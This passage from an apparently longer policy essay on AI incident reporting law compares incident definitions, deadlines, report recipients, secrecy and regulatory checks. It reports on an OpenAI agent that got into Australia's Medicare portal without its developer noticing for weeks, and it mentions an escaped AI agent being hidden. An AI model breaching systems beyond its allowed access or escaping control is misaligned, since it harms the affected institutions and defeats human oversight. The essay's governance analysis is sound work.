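Neither case took place under European or Californian law, but the definitions there lead to very different answers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these definitions. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) summarises the separate list in the European code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Definition | The agent's breach | The cancelled benefits |
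|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: death or serious harm to health, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment | Probably not serious | Possibly serious, as a breach of rights |
| EU code of practice, which adds cybersecurity breaches | Probably serious | Not covered, because no general-purpose model was involved |
| California's SB 53: mainly death, injury or catastrophe | Not serious | Not covered |
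| AI Incident Database, a public archive: any alleged harm or near harm involving AI | An incident | An incident |

A law on AI might not cover the benefits software at all, because a program that follows fixed rules may not count as AI. A government that wants to protect people from automated decisions should therefore apply the duty to those decisions, whatever technology makes them.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) tests a set of reporting criteria on ten AI incidents and compares the criteria with existing laws. It finds that the EU AI Act and SB 53 mostly require reports only after someone has been harmed, which is too late if a model has just helped a stranger with a biological weapon. By contrast, World Health Organization rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox.

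Gomez and colleagues also criticise both laws for judging each incident separately. No national regulator would notice one cancelled payment, but 964 with the same cause are a serious failure. European banks already have to add together computer failures that share a cause. Other harms can't be divided into separate incidents. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For these harms, Gomez and colleagues suggest a report whenever the rate changes abnormally, much as banks track losses from fraud.

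#### The deadline

OpenAI told the Australian government about the breach 83 days after it happened. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent got in on 19 June, OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, and it emailed the government on 10 September.

California gives companies 15 days from discovery to report, so OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, only two weeks before OpenAI sent it. Even the three-day deadline in European privacy law would have brought the report forward by only 26 days, because OpenAI apparently spent most of the 83 days unaware of what its agent had done. A deadline that starts at discovery can also give companies a reason not to look, so it needs to come with a duty to monitor agents.

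The deadline would have made a much bigger difference in the benefits case. The employment department paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 but didn't brief the Ombudsman until 27 November, 146 days later. A 15-day deadline, counted from the pause, would have brought the briefing forward by 131 days.

#### The recipient

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for tips from the public. Staff first looked at it almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. A law could fix this cheaply by naming one office with someone on duty at all times.

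In the benefits case, the department was at fault and was the first to know, so it needed to report to someone independent, such as the Ombudsman, who could investigate and publish the findings. The job seekers needed to know even more urgently, because they could have appealed. Telling them would not have helped attackers, but publishing the weakness in the Medicare portal before engineers had repaired it might have done so.

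California favours secrecy for both kinds of information. Officials may share SB 53 incident reports with the governor, the legislature and federal agencies, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). This gives the government more power over companies without giving citizens much over either. Californians can still submit their own reports, which is useful because companies miss a lot. In one analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

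#### Does reporting work?

Aviation has the most encouraging record of incident reporting. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. If they do so within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation. Flying has become much safer over that period, although better aircraft and training also helped. Reporting has worked less well for medicines. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that doctors and others typically failed to report about 94% of side effects.

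So a legal duty to report incidents may produce few reports, and heavy penalties for the incidents themselves could produce even fewer. Australia has tried a compromise for cyberattacks. Its law gives businesses 72 hours to report a ransomware payment and limits how officials can use information that companies give the national cyber security coordinator (Parliament of Australia, *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*). An AI law could similarly punish companies severely for failing to report and restrict the use of honest reports against the companies that make them, but it shouldn't bar victims from suing on other evidence.

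### Agreement without shared reasons

People who disagree about which AI risks matter most can still support the same rule. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without settling why. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights is an example. Countries with Christian, Muslim and Buddhist majorities voted for it in 1948, though they would not have agreed on where rights come from.

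In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Stix and Maas applied the idea to AI two years before the quarrel over the pause letter. They proposed that researchers worried about near-term problems and those worried about long-term ones cooperate on selected policies while keeping their own views. They also accepted that such agreements can be brittle, work best as a stopgap, and may lead to principles too vague to guide anyone.

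Whistleblower protection is a good candidate for reducing both kinds of harm. An engineer who finds that her employer hid a failed bias test and one who finds that it hid an escaped AI agent both need protection from dismissal. Audits are another candidate, since people focused on present harms and people focused on existential risk both want outsiders to check what companies say.

SB 53 partly fits the idea. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic inequality, and two AI groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. According to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, the bill combined incident reports and whistleblower protection with plans for CalCompute, a public computing platform for "safe and equitable" research. But this was also an ordinary bargain in which each group got something it wanted. The new whistleblower protection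 mainly covers employees who report catastrophic dangers, so the engineer with the bias test would have to rely on older, more general law.

The agreement breaks down when officials need to know a rule's purpose to apply it. Suppose both sides supported a pause. Someone who feared losing control of AI would end the pause when developers could show that their models were safe, while someone who feared job loss might end it when workers had a new safety net. The government would have to choose between these conditions as soon as it considered lifting the pause.

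Open models cause a more immediate conflict between people who fear misuse and people who fear a few companies' power. Postponing the argument doesn't help, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Secrecy causes a similar conflict. People who fear misuse want dangerous details kept out of incident reports, but a journalist may need those details to find out whether the government is abusing its own AI.

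It is also easier to agree on stopping a law than on writing one. When the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, the ban's opponents didn't have to agree on which state laws they liked. Writing new rules takes more agreement, and Just Security warned in 2023 that arguing over short-term and long-term problems could delay every kind of regulation.

### Limits on the new powers

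Every tool in the table can be abused. A licensing office could refuse a licence to a company that criticised the president, and an inspector could pass trade secrets to a rival or an intelligence service. Legislators can reduce these dangers when they write the law.

Judicial review lets a company or citizen ask a court whether officials acted legally. It helped Anthropic in one court and failed in another, where the judges were much more willing to trust the government on national security. A law can make review more useful by requiring officials to give written reasons, setting a quick timetable and letting judges see secret evidence. But there must first be such a law. The research institute LawAI argues that the executive should not normally create a comprehensive licensing scheme without Congress, yet the Commerce Department used powers meant for exports to take Fable 5 off the market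 in June 2026.

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The Patriot Act of 2001 put sunset clauses on its most disputed powers, but Congress kept renewing them. The power used to collect phone records in bulk lapsed only in 2020, five years after the bulk collection had stopped. Sunset clauses therefore work better if the agency must first publish how often it used the power and what that achieved, so that legislators can judge whether to renew it.

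Requiring governments to publish summaries can also protect citizens when individual reports have to stay secret. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incidents reported under SB 53, without naming the companies. Citizens will be able to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which developer to avoid.

Separation of powers means giving different jobs to different bodies. In American aviation, one agency investigates crashes and another writes the rules, so investigators can criticise the regulator. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want similar checks throughout AI policy, among citizens, governments, companies and AI systems. Treating AI systems as a separate power seems unwise for liability, since a company could then blame its AI agent.

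Australia's plan only partly separates the jobs. A new regulator would impose penalties, while the AI Safety Institute, which belongs to the industry department, would test models. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident*, which called OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate", also recommended encouraging AI companies to set up in Australia and exploring staff exchanges with them. Exchanges would bring in badly needed expertise, but some officials would then be checking the work of former colleagues or future employers. The law should at least keep those officials out of decisions about those companies.

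These safeguards don't work if officials can ignore them. The 2022 law that gave Australian job seekers a fairer hearing also required the head of the employment department to set up a Digital Protections Framework. In August 2025, more than three years later, the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that it still didn't exist. Parliament could have prevented this by barring the department from cancelling benefits automatically until the framework was in place.
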